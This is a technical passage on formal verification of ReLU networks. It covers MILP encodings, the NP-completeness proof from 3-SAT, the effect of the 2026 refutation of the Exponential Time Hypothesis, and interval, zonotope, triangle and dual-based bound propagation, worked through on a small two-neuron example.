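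In the running example, minimising y only requires minimising a1 + a2 subject to a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z for each neuron. This sets each a to the larger of 0 and z, which is the ReLU, so no δ is needed. Maximising y instead increases each a, so the two inequalities with δ are needed to stop it at the ReLU value. If the output has positive weights on k of n unstable neurons and negative weights on the rest, the upper bound needs k binary variables and the lower bound needs n - k. Together they need n, instead of the usual 2n. The harder of the two problems is easiest when the signs are evenly balanced, so Xu and colleagues suggest balancing them to design networks that are easier to verify.

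Neurons in earlier layers don't benefit directly, because their values feed into further ReLUs and nothing pushes them in a single direction. The LayerABS verifier gets around this by treating each layer in turn as if it were the last. Halving the variables reduces the computation needed to find tight bounds for that layer, and those bounds then fix some neurons in later layers. LayerABS's largest reductions in verification time were 58.3% compared with Tjeng and colleagues' tool, 74.5% compared with Marabou (the successor to Reluplex) and 66.7% compared with β-CROWN, which splits cases on graphics processors.

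Xu and colleagues also state that if P ≠ NP, no encoding can use fewer variables for the earlier layers. That assumption seems too weak to support the claim for all encodings. It rules out polynomial-time algorithms, but an encoding with the square root of the usual number of variables could still take more than polynomial time to solve. It is safer to read the result as applying only to encodings built from these absolute values.

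### A logic formula disguised as a network

NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody knows whether any NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm; this is the P versus NP question.

The standard way to prove a problem NP-hard is to show that it can express another NP-hard problem, here 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses joined by "and", and each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". The question is whether some assignment of true and false makes the whole formula true. For example:

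(X1 or X2 or X3) and (not X1 or not X2 or X3)

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, turn such a formula into a network with one hidden layer. Each logical variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Each clause becomes a ReLU that measures whether the clause fails:

```
c1 = ReLU(1 - x1 - x2 - x3)
c2 = ReLU(1 - (1 - x1) - (1 - x2) - x3) = ReLU(x1 + x2 - x3 - 1)
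```

If all inputs are 0 or 1, c1 is 1 when all three variables are false and 0 otherwise, and c2 is 1 only when X1 and X2 are true and X3 is false.

The inputs can also take values such as 0.4, which have no logical meaning. To exclude them, the network gets two more ReLUs for each input:

hi = ReLU(1/2 - xi) + ReLU(xi - 1/2).

This is the distance of xi from 1/2, so it reaches its maximum of 1/2 only when xi is 0 or 1. The output is

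y = h1 + h2 + h3 - c1 - c2.

The value of y never exceeds 3/2. It equals 3/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and both clauses are satisfied, so y can reach 3/2 exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. The input (1, 0, 0) gives 3/2, whereas (1, 1, 0) violates the second clause and gives 1/2.

A formula with n variables and m clauses needs a network with 2n + m ReLUs, which a computer can construct in polynomial time. If a complete verifier could always decide in polynomial time whether y reaches n/2, it could also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Searching for counterexamples is therefore NP-hard.

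The search is also in NP, so it is NP-complete. The obvious evidence to check is the counterexample itself, but Sälzer and Lange point out that this argument needs a limit on how many digits the counterexample has. They propose the on/off pattern of the ReLUs as evidence instead, because once the pattern is fixed, only a linear program remains. (Proving a property means showing that no counterexample exists, so that task is complete for the complementary class, coNP.)

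The first proof of NP-completeness, which Katz and colleagues published with Reluplex, contained an error in its treatment of fractional inputs. They meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 by requiring max(0, ε - x) + max(0, x - 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small ε. But x = 1/2 also meets this requirement, because the sum is then 0. They later repaired the proof in a slightly different way from Sälzer and Lange.

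### Small networks, rough answers and smooth activations

The construction needs only one hidden layer and one output, so verification is hard even for shallow networks. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem also stays NP-hard when every weight and bias must be zero, one fixed positive value or one fixed negative value.

Limiting the number of inputs makes verification easier if the network is also shallow. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) gives an algorithm for networks with one hidden layer. Its running time is polynomial in the number of neurons but exponential in the number of inputs. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that verifying networks with many layers remains NP-hard even with a single input and a single output.

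The more general method is to list all the regions on which the network is affine and solve an LP on each. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this takes about n^((ℓ-1)d) steps, times a polynomial in the size of the input file, for a network with d inputs and ℓ - 1 hidden layers of at most n neurons. For the running example, the formula gives 2^2 = 4, matching the four triangles. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the formula gives 50^30, or about 10^51. That is far fewer than 2^300, but still too many to carry out.

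Approximating a network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard, even with one hidden layer, as Froese and colleagues prove. Such an approximation would settle the NP-hard question of whether the maximum is above zero, since it must return zero when the true maximum is zero and a positive number when it is positive. The relaxations in the following sections run in polynomial time, so unless P = NP, none of them can guarantee a bound within a fixed factor of the true maximum on every network.

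Whether a complete verifier is known to exist depends on the activation function. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows that the search for a counterexample stays in NP for any piecewise linear activation, so a complete verifier exists, even if it is slow. For smooth activations such as the sigmoid, nobody knows whether a complete verifier can exist. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that this question is equivalent to an open problem posed by Alfred Tarski, which asks whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that involves addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Sound but incomplete verifiers can still work on sigmoid networks because they only need to bound the curve.

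### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness alone doesn't establish how slow exact verification has to be. Researchers have often derived more precise lower bounds by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^o(n) time, where o(n) is any quantity that grows more slowly than n. Under the strong version (SETH), the best possible running time also approaches that of trying all 2^n assignments as clauses get longer.

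Both are false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes them. The one in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the satisfying assignments, and its proof has a computer-checked version. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), the approach takes 2^O(n log log n/√log n) time. The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n, and the running time is still far from polynomial. P versus NP therefore remains open, and every NP-hardness result above stands.

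Some published bounds for verification did depend on ETH. Froese and colleagues used it to argue that listing the affine regions is "essentially optimal". For a fixed number of layers, they derived a lower bound of n^Ω(d), where the exponent grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs, d. For a fixed number of inputs, they derived n^Ω(ℓ), where ℓ is the number of layers. They derived similar bounds for computing a network's Lipschitz constant, which measures how fast its output can change. The latest version of their paper dates from September 2026, a month before the refutation. *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (2025) assumes ETH and SETH for its lower bounds on mathematical computations with networks, so those bounds are no longer supported either.

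This removes the reason for believing the bounds, but it doesn't show that they are false or provide a faster verifier. Froese and colleagues also prove, without ETH, that verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, d, and harder still for deeper networks. This makes it unlikely that any algorithm runs in f(d) times a fixed power of the network's size, for any function f. That conclusion depends on the assumption that FPT ≠ W[1], meaning that some problems in W[1] have no algorithm of this form. ETH used to imply this assumption, which now has to be made separately. It is also weaker than ETH, because it doesn't exclude an exponent such as √d in place of d. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) investigates which bounds can be recovered from it.

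In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose another replacement, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms are too slow to contradict. They prove it equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1-ε)) time for any constant ε above 0, and show that the usual way of deriving lower bounds still works under it. The formula network above is a good candidate for this method because its number of ReLUs is at most twice the number of variables and clauses. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, no complete verifier can handle every network with N ReLUs in 2^(N^(1-ε)) time, which is only slightly weaker than the bound ETH would have given.

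It is less clear whether verification itself now has a subexponential algorithm. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT carries over to any problem that can be translated into 3-SAT without adding too many variables, and lists problems for which a condition on the whole solution hinders such a translation. Verification may face a similar obstacle, since a single system of linear inequalities links all its on/off choices.

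The new algorithms make no practical difference to verifiers. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points* reports that no variant of Anthropic's method gains anything below about 2^6000 variables.

### Why trained networks can be easier

A hardness theorem describes the worst case, so a particular trained network may be easier to verify. The difficulty depends mainly on the number of unstable neurons, k, because a verifier never needs more than 2^k linear programs, however many stable neurons there are. In the network built from the 3-SAT formula, all eight neurons are unstable over the input region, but real queries can have far fewer unstable neurons. If we restrict the running example to inputs within 0.1 of (0.8, 0), z1 and z2 both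 stay between 0.6 and 1. Both neurons are then always on, so the network reduces to y = 2x1, and we can find its maximum of 1.8 without splitting.

Tjeng and colleagues' first reason why their verifier could handle such large networks is that a large fraction of the ReLUs were always on or always off over the small region around an image. Their second is that many wrong classes could never have the highest score, so the verifier could drop them from the problem. In the experiment described earlier, the median number of cases searched was zero, so the preparation alone settled the question for at least half of the images.

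There is no simple way to tell in advance which networks are easy to verify. The hard examples use one hidden layer and ordinary weights, so neither the architecture nor the range of the weights distinguishes them. Hard cases can also arise without carefully chosen weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) describes a result that, even after random noise is added to a network's parameters, no polynomial-time verification method works in general unless NP problems have efficient randomised algorithms, which most researchers doubt.

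Size is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Reluplex timed out on property 7 of ACAS Xu, which concerns a network with 300 ReLUs, while Tjeng and colleagues' verifier proved robustness for networks more than 300 times as large. The solvers differed, but so did the input regions. Property 7 covers almost the whole operating range of the aircraft, while each robustness query allowed only small changes to a single image.

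## Replacing each neuron by linear inequalities

Exact methods split an unstable neuron into two cases. A relaxation keeps a single problem and replaces the equation a = max(z, 0) with inequalities that the ReLU always satisfies.

### Why a relaxed bound is valid

Let S be the set of all values (x, z, a, y) that the network can produce for inputs in X, and let R be any set that contains S. A relaxation maximises the same objective over R instead of S. The proof that its optimum r is a valid bound takes two lines:

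```
S lies inside R, so  p* = max of c·y over S  ≤  max of c·y over R = r.
If r ≤ d, then p* ≤ d, so the property holds.
```

If r exceeds d, the relaxation alone doesn't show whether the property holds, because the point of R that attains r may lie outside S. In the running example, every relaxation below gives an upper bound of 3 or more, which can't distinguish the true claim "y is at most 2.5" from the false claim "y is at most 1.9". A verifier can still run the network on the input where the relaxation reached its maximum to check whether that input is a counterexample.

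*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a general method for constructing R. It keeps the affine layers unchanged and replaces each activation a = σ(z) with two inequalities, which bound a below by one function of z and above by another for every z between l and u. If the lower function is convex and the upper one is concave, the region between them is convex, and so is the whole problem. The three relaxations below differ only in the region they use to enclose the graph of the ReLU.

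### Interval arithmetic: a rectangle

Interval arithmetic keeps one lower and one upper bound for each neuron. If the input to a layer lies in a box with centre c and radius r, where r lists half the width of each side, then the affine step gives a box with centre Wc + b and radius |W|r, where |W| is the matrix of absolute weights. The absolute values appear because, in the worst case, each input entry sits at the end of its interval that moves the output furthest from its centre. A ReLU never decreases as z grows, so applying it to both ends of the interval for z gives the interval for a.

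Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, point out that this takes two matrix multiplications per layer, so bounding a network costs about as much as running it twice. In the running example, the calculation is:

```
input:   centre (0, 0), radius (1, 1)
z1, z2:  centre 0, radius 1 + 1 = 2, so each lies in [-2, 2]
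a1, a2:  each lies in [0, 2]
y:       lies in [0, 4]
```

The bound of 4 requires a1 and a2 to both equal 2, which no input in the square achieves. The intervals don't capture the fact that both neurons depend on the same two inputs. The region for each neuron is a rectangle in the plane of z and a. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes that this rectangle discards the relation between the two values. It even contains the point z = -2, a = 2, which the neuron cannot produce.

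The error compounds with depth. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, isolate the effect by removing the activations, which leaves a product of weight matrices. If every input has radius ε, the radii are:

```
exact:      |W(L) ... W(1)| ε
intervals:  |W(L)| ... |W(1)| ε
```

The exact formula takes absolute values only after positive and negative contributions have cancelled, whereas the interval formula takes them at every layer, which prevents the cancellation. Without its ReLUs, the running example computes z1 + z2 = 2x1, which has radius 2, but the interval formula gives 4.

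Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the exact radius to the interval radius the tightness. For two layers of random weights with a hidden layer of 500 neurons between them, they calculate a tightness of about 0.056, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide. Their bound for deeper networks applies this factor once for every two layers, so with six layers of that width the intervals would be more than 5,000 times too wide. Training doesn't necessarily help. A small image classifier trained to resist attacks had a tightness of about 0.001, measured for input regions so small that no neuron was unstable. Networks trained with interval bounds can reach a tightness close to 1, but they are less accurate, as a later section discusses.

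Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that for any network that classifies just three points, whatever its weights, interval arithmetic fails to verify some true specification about those points.

### Zonotopes: a parallelogram

A zonotope records which uncertainties the neurons share. It is the set of points c + Ge, where c is the centre, G is a matrix, and each entry of e lies between -1 and 1. Each column of G, called a generator, is a direction in which the point can move. An affine layer x ↦ Wx + b maps the zonotope exactly, turning c into Wc + b and G into WG. Each coordinate ranges over its centre value plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in its row of G.

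In the running example, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 - e2. Their sum is 2e1, because the e2 terms cancel automatically. Interval arithmetic missed this cancellation.

An unstable ReLU bends the set, and the result is no longer a zonotope. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, therefore enclose the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope λ. With a shallow slope, the lower line passes through the origin and the upper line must reach the point (u, u), which leaves a vertical gap of (1 - λ)u. This gap shrinks as λ grows. With a steep slope, the upper line must instead pass through (l, 0), and the gap is -λl, which grows with λ. The gap is smallest where the two expressions agree, at λ = u/(u - l). Half of that smallest gap is μ = -ul/(2(u - l)), and the new value is

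a = λz + μ + μe',

where e' is a new entry between -1 and 1 that stands for the error. Each unstable neuron thus adds one generator. In the running example, l = -2 and u = 2 give λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/2:

```
a1 = 0.5(e1 + e2) + 0.5 + 0.5 e3
a2 = 0.5(e1 - e2) + 0.5 + 0.5 e4
y  = 1 + e1 + 0.5 e3 + 0.5 e4,  so y lies in [1 - 2, 1 + 2] = [-1, 3]
```

The upper bound falls from 4 to 3. The lower bound gets worse because the lower line allows a to be -1 at z = -2, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Zonotope bounds are therefore not always tighter than interval bounds, but a verifier that computes both can intersect the ranges to get [0, 3].

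*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses the same network as an example, with both inputs in [0, 1]. On these inputs z1 cannot be negative, so only the second neuron adds a generator. The paper reports an output range of [0, 3], but its new generator has size 0.5, where the formula above gives 0.25. With 0.25 the range is [0, 2.5], which would be just enough to prove the property on that quarter of the square.

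The method's computing time also depends mainly on the number of generators. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes how generators accumulate in large networks and slow the analysis, since the time for each operation grows at least in proportion to their number.

### The triangle relaxation

The tightest convex region around a single ReLU is a triangle. It was the approximation that Ehlers used in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*:

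```
a ≥ 0
a ≥ z
a ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l)
```

The first two lines follow from the definition of the ReLU. The third is the inequality that came from relaxing δ in the previous section. Its boundary is the line through the ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), with slope u/(u - l). The ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above this line between them.

The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. Its corners, (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), all lie on the graph, so any convex set that contains the graph must contain these corners and therefore the whole triangle.

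At z = 0, the vertical distance from the corner to the upper line is -ul/(u - l). The area of the triangle is half this distance times the width u - l, or -ul/2. Halving both l and u reduces the area to a quarter. For a fixed width, the area is largest when zero lies midway between l and u.

With triangles in place of the ReLUs, the running example is a linear program:

```
maximise    a1 + a2
subject to  -1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1,  -1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
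            z1 = x1 + x2,  z2 = x1 - x2
            a1 ≥ 0,  a1 ≥ z1,  a1 ≤ (z1 + 2)/2
            a2 ≥ 0,  a2 ≥ z2,  a2 ≤ (z2 + 2)/2
```

Adding the two upper limits gives a1 + a2 ≤ (z1 + z2 + 4)/2. Since z1 + z2 = 2x1, the right-hand side is x1 + 2, which is at most 3. The point x1 = 1, x2 = 0 reaches this bound with a1 = a2 = 1.5. The real network outputs 1 + 1 = 2 there, so the point is not a counterexample, and the verifier must return "unknown".

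| Relaxation | Shape | Area | Area in the example | Range found for y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | Rectangle | u(u - l) | 8 | [0, 4] |
| Zonotope | Parallelogram | -ul | 4 | [-1, 3] |
| Triangle | Triangle | -ul/2 | 2 | [0, 3] |
| None (exact) | Two line segments | 0 | 0 | [0, 2] |

The zonotope and the triangle give the same upper bound here because they share an upper edge, and maximising y puts both neurons on that edge. The triangle does better on the lower bound, and in deeper networks where a neuron's value enters later layers with a negative weight.

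The same approach works for max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several values. Ehlers requires the output to be at least as large as every input, and bounds it from above using the inputs' lower bounds. For two inputs between 0 and 1, the upper limit is their sum, which allows an output of 2 when both inputs are 1. Salman and colleagues point out that these constraints are not optimal, although Ehlers describes them as the tightest linear ones possible. In the two-input example, also requiring the output to be at most 1 tightens them.

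### Finding l and u in deep networks

Each neuron's triangle requires a lower and an upper bound on its z. In the first hidden layer, interval arithmetic gives the exact bounds, because each z is an affine function of inputs that vary independently. From the second layer on, the incoming values depend on one another, so the bounds from interval arithmetic become loose.

The standard remedy is to solve two LPs per neuron, one to minimise z and one to maximise it, subject to the relaxed constraints of all earlier layers. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) explains that the natural order is from input to output, since each layer's bounds define the triangles used for the next. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs. The first 50 have exact interval bounds, so the other 250 need 500 LPs before the final one. Larger networks can need millions. Salman and colleagues'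 experiments, which solved such LPs to optimality, took more than 22 years of processor time. The next section shows how to get bounds from these LPs without running a solver.

Errors compound here too, because bounds that are too wide in one layer make its triangles too large, which widens the bounds in the next layer and can make stable neurons look unstable. Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* by comparing LP bounds on 96 handwritten-digit networks with bounds from MILPs, which use exact ReLUs. The two were very close overall, but the relative gap grew exponentially from layer to layer. In the worst case, which occurred in a network with ten hidden layers, the LP bound was twice the MILP bound.

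Badilla and colleagues then used both sets of bounds in verification problems. The LP bounds were much faster to compute and gave better results overall, but the MILP bounds did best on the deepest networks. They suggest using bounds that are very quick to compute in the first layers, LPs in the middle and MILPs at the end.

Ehlers strengthened the LPs by including the specification. Since the verifier is looking for a counterexample, it can add the violation of the property as a constraint and bound each neuron again. The new bounds only need to hold for counterexamples. If the constraints become infeasible, no counterexample exists.

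This is enough to settle the running example. A counterexample would need a1 + a2 > 2.5. The LP above showed that a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 2, so x1 would have to exceed 0.5. Then z1 and z2 would both lie between -0.5 and 2, instead of -2 and 2. The upper side of each triangle becomes a ≤ 0.8(z + 0.5), and adding the two gives

a1 + a2 ≤ 0.8(2x1 + 1) ≤ 2.4.

This contradicts a1 + a2 > 2.5, so the property holds. The proof uses only linear programs, without splitting any neuron into cases. It succeeds because the property has some slack. With a limit of 2.1, one round of tightening would not be enough, and larger networks often leave a gap that further rounds cannot close.

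### Stable neurons cost nothing

A stable neuron needs no relaxation because its equation is already linear. An LP can include the equation exactly, and a zonotope needs no new generator. If all neurons are stable, both methods return the true range. In the running example, this happens for inputs within 0.1 of (0.8, 0), where x1 = 0.8 + 0.1e1 and x2 = 0.1e2. The zonotope gives y = 1.6 + 0.2e1, whose range of 1.4 to 1.8 is exact. Interval arithmetic gives 1.2 to 2.0 because it ignores the dependence between the neurons, even when both are stable.

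Mao and colleagues put the share of unstable neurons at about 1% for the networks and perturbation radii that researchers typically study. That share rises with the radius. Singh and colleagues tested their zonotope verifier, DeepZ, on a digit classifier with 34,688 hidden neurons, trained to be easy to verify:

| Perturbation radius ε | Images proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 5 seconds |
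| 0.2 | 79% | 7 seconds |
| 0.3 | 37% | 17 seconds |

More unstable neurons mean more generators, which accounts for the longer times. Some of the unproved images may have real adversarial examples at the larger radii, so the looseness of the method may not be the only reason the percentages fall.

### Smooth activations

Many networks use curved activation functions, such as the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(-z)), which rises from 0 to 1 and is convex below z = 0 and concave above it. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses this shape to choose the lines that bound the curve. Where the curve is concave, the chord between its end points lies below it and any tangent lies above it. Where it is convex, the chord lies above it and any tangent lies below it.

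If the range from l to u includes zero, neither rule applies to the whole range. Singh and colleagues use a construction that works in every case. They take the slope of the curve at each end, call the smaller one λ, and draw a line with slope λ through each end point. The sigmoid is steepest at zero and flattens on both sides, so its slope between l and u is never less than λ. The curve therefore stays above the line through its left end and below the line through its right end. For z between -2 and 2, λ is about 0.105 and the vertical gap between the lines is 0.34, compared with 0.76 for an interval.

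The tightest convex region around a curve like the sigmoid has curved edges, so no finite set of linear inequalities describes it exactly. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) defines a neuron with any activation as stable if there is no gap between its upper and lower lines. A sigmoid neuron is stable in this sense only if its input is constant, so practically every sigmoid neuron adds some error.

The best enclosure of one neuron need not give the best bound for the network, so the choice of lines is not obvious. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) compared three tools on 20 sigmoid networks. VeriNet proved a larger safe radius than DeepCert on one network with five hidden layers, but a smaller one on another network with the same number of hidden layers.

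Newer activations have more complicated shapes. GELU, which many language models use, is concave below -√2 and above √2 and convex in between, as *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) sets out in deriving its bounds. Working out the cases by hand for every new function is slow and invites mistakes. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, replace this work with a single rule. For any activation f and any slope m, the line mz + s lies above f between l and u if

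s = maximum over z in [l, u] of (f(z) - mz).

The corresponding minimum gives a lower line. For a ReLU with bounds of -2 and 2 and a slope of 1/2, the rule gives s = 1, which is the upper side of the triangle. A formula gives the maximum for some functions. For the rest, Kern and colleagues use a limit on how steep f can be to enclose it between two piecewise linear functions, then find the maximum over the pieces. Every slope gives a valid line, so a program can try many slopes and keep the ones that best bound the network's output.

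The benefit depends heavily on the activation and the network. Kern and colleagues tested 100 handwritten digits on a network with the activation z·tanh(z). Attacks left 95 that might be robust. The new method proved 86 of these robust, and the best earlier tool proved 11. With GELU, the new method proved only two more than the best earlier tool, 75 against 73. On a CIFAR-10 network with z·tanh(z), attacks left 56 of 100 images that might be robust, and the new method proved none of them robust. Attention layers multiply variables together, so they need enclosures in more than two dimensions. A later section covers how well verifiers handle these layers.

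## Bounds from duality and matrix products

Solving LPs to find l and u for every neuron, as in the previous section, is too slow for large networks. Salman and colleagues used a cluster with 1,000 processor nodes to solve theirs. General-purpose solvers also make poor use of graphics processors (GPUs), because each step of a method such as simplex depends on the result of the step before. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) identifies heavy computation and lack of parallelism as the main limits on LP-based verifiers. The methods below compute bounds without a solver, using products of weight matrices, which GPUs handle very well.

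### Multiplying the layers' norms

The crudest bound of this kind multiplies the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. A ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so the network can't increase a distance by more than the product of these norms, which is therefore an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant.

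In the running example, the first layer computes z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 - x2. Since z1² + z2² = 2(x1² + x2²), it stretches every vector by exactly √2. The output layer adds two numbers, and its norm is also √2, so the product is 2. The output is 0 at the origin, and no point of the square is further than √2 from the origin. Therefore

y ≤ 2 × √2 ≈ 2.83.

This bound isn't tight enough to prove that y is at most 2.5, but it is better than the triangle relaxation's bound of 3. The example is favourable to the method because the product happens to be exact: in the right-hand triangle y = 2x1, which has a slope of 2. All of the error comes from replacing the square with the disc around it, where y reaches 2.83 at (√2, 0), outside the square. This replacement loosens the bound much more for images, because the corners of a box of radius ε around a 784-pixel image are 28ε from its centre.

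The bound usually becomes much looser with depth. The product of the layers' norms equals the norm of the combined layers only if each layer's most stretched output points in the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, each has norm 2 and the product of the norms is 4, but together the layers leave every vector unchanged. For ten such pairs, the product is more than a million. The bound is also loose for random weights. A large square random matrix scaled to preserve the length of a typical vector has a norm of about 2. For ten such matrices, the product of the norms is about 1,024, but the norm of their product is only about 5.3.

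Norms also don't reflect which ReLUs are off in the input region. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, say this is why norm-based bounds can be very loose. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, measured a closely related bound, which encloses each layer's values in a box. Their test network had two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and random weights. For a perturbation radius of 0.05, one output ranged from 1.81 to 1.85, while the box bound ranged from -11.68 to 13.47. Their own bound, which uses LP duality, stayed close to the true range.

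### Linear programming duality

Any linear program can be written as: maximise c·v subject to Mv ≤ q, where v lists the variables and each row of M and q is one inequality. Multiply each inequality by a number λi ≥ 0 and add them up. (λ was a slope in the previous section.) If the left-hand sides add up to the objective, so that λM = c, then every feasible v satisfies

c·v = λMv ≤ λ·q.

The numbers λi are called multipliers or dual variables. Finding the multipliers with the smallest λ·q is itself a linear program, the dual of the original. The inequality above is called weak duality. By strong duality, if the original program has an optimum, the best multipliers give a bound equal to that optimum.

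The previous section's proof that y is at most 3 in the relaxed running example was a dual solution. Here it is next to a worse one:

| Inequality | Best multipliers | Other valid multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| a1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a2 ≤ (x1 - x2)/2 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 ≤ 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 ≤ 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| -x2 ≤ 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Bound on a1 + a2** | **3** | **4** |

In both columns, the terms in x1 and x2 cancel and leave a bound on a1 + a2. The second column includes unnecessary work on x2 and gives the same bound as interval arithmetic, but its proof is just as valid.

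Any feasible dual point proves a bound, however it was found, so a verifier doesn't have to solve the LP to optimality. It can guess the multipliers, or improve them for a while and stop. Stopping early on the original program doesn't give an upper bound. If a solver maximising a1 + a2 stops at a feasible point with a value of, say, 2.4, the maximum could still be higher by an unknown amount.

### The Wong-Kolter dual

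Wong and Kolter found a rule that produces valid multipliers for an entire network in one backward pass. They wrote it for the minimum of a margin, but the derivation for a maximum differs only in signs.

The pass starts at the output and removes one layer at a time. Suppose that it has reached an unstable neuron and that the current bound contains the term ga, where a is the neuron's output and g is its coefficient. The three sides of the neuron's triangle each get a multiplier of at least 0:

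```
a ≤ s(z - l),  where s = u/(u - l)     multiplier λ
-a ≤ 0                                 multiplier μ
z - a ≤ 0                              multiplier τ
```

The multipliers must reproduce the coefficient of a, so λ - μ - τ = g. Adding the three inequalities then gives

ga ≤ λs(z - l) - τz.

The bound no longer contains a, only the neuron's input z. It remains to choose the multipliers. In an optimal solution, an inequality has a positive multiplier only if it holds with equality. A point can't lie on the upper side of the triangle and on a lower side at once, except at a corner, so Wong and Kolter set either λ or μ + τ to zero. If g is positive, then λ = g. If g is negative, then μ + τ = -g, and the only freedom left is how to divide this amount between the two lower sides. Let α, a number between 0 and 1, be the share that goes to τ. The rule is then:

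```
g ≥ 0:   ga ≤ sgz - slg
g < 0:   ga ≤ αgz
```

The remaining steps are exact. A neuron that is always on leaves its coefficient unchanged, and one that is always off sets it to zero. For an affine layer, substituting z = Wa + b turns a row of coefficients g on z into gW on a and adds the constant g·b to the bound.

The dual pass closely resembles backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training. Both start at the output and multiply by each weight matrix in turn. At each ReLU, backpropagation multiplies by 1 if the neuron is on and by 0 if it is off. The dual pass does the same for stable neurons and multiplies by s or α for unstable ones. *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (Tao, Tong and Tan, 2026) explains the resemblance by treating every intermediate value in a program as an equation that must hold. Backpropagation then computes the multipliers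 of those equations.

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. Wong and Kolter used α = s, so that the multiplication no longer depends on the sign of g and the whole pass is linear. This choice replaces the triangle with the parallelogram that zonotopes use.

This shortcut loosens the bounds more for some networks than for others. Salman and colleagues compared it with solving every LP to optimality on handwritten-digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. For a normally trained network and a radius of 0.02, 35.11% of the test images were either misclassified or not proved robust with Wong and Kolter's algorithm, compared with 26.41% when the LPs were solved to optimality. For a network trained to do well on the dual bound, with a radius of 0.1, the figures were 18.32% and 17.24%.

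### Linear bound propagation

One can also describe the calculation without mentioning multipliers, by drawing one line above each activation function and one below it. Zhang and colleagues developed this version under the name CROWN, and Singh and colleagues developed a very similar method, DeepPoly. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes DeepPoly as more precise than zonotopes on neural networks. The core procedure is called back-substitution. To find an upper bound on c·y, in the notation used earlier for a network with K layers:

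```
g = c,  const = 0
for k = K, K-1, ..., 1:
    const = const + g·b(k)
    g = g W(k)                       (g now multiplies a(k-1))
    if k = 1, stop                   (a(0) is the input x)
    for each neuron j in layer k-1:
        always on:            keep gj
        always off:           gj = 0
        unstable, gj ≥ 0:     const = const - s l gj,  then gj = s gj
        unstable, gj < 0:     gj = α gj
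bound = g·x0 + ε(|g1| + ... + |gn|) + const
```

For an upper bound on the output, we replace a with its upper line if gj is positive and its lower line if gj is negative, so the replacement never makes the expression smaller. For a lower bound, the two choices swap.

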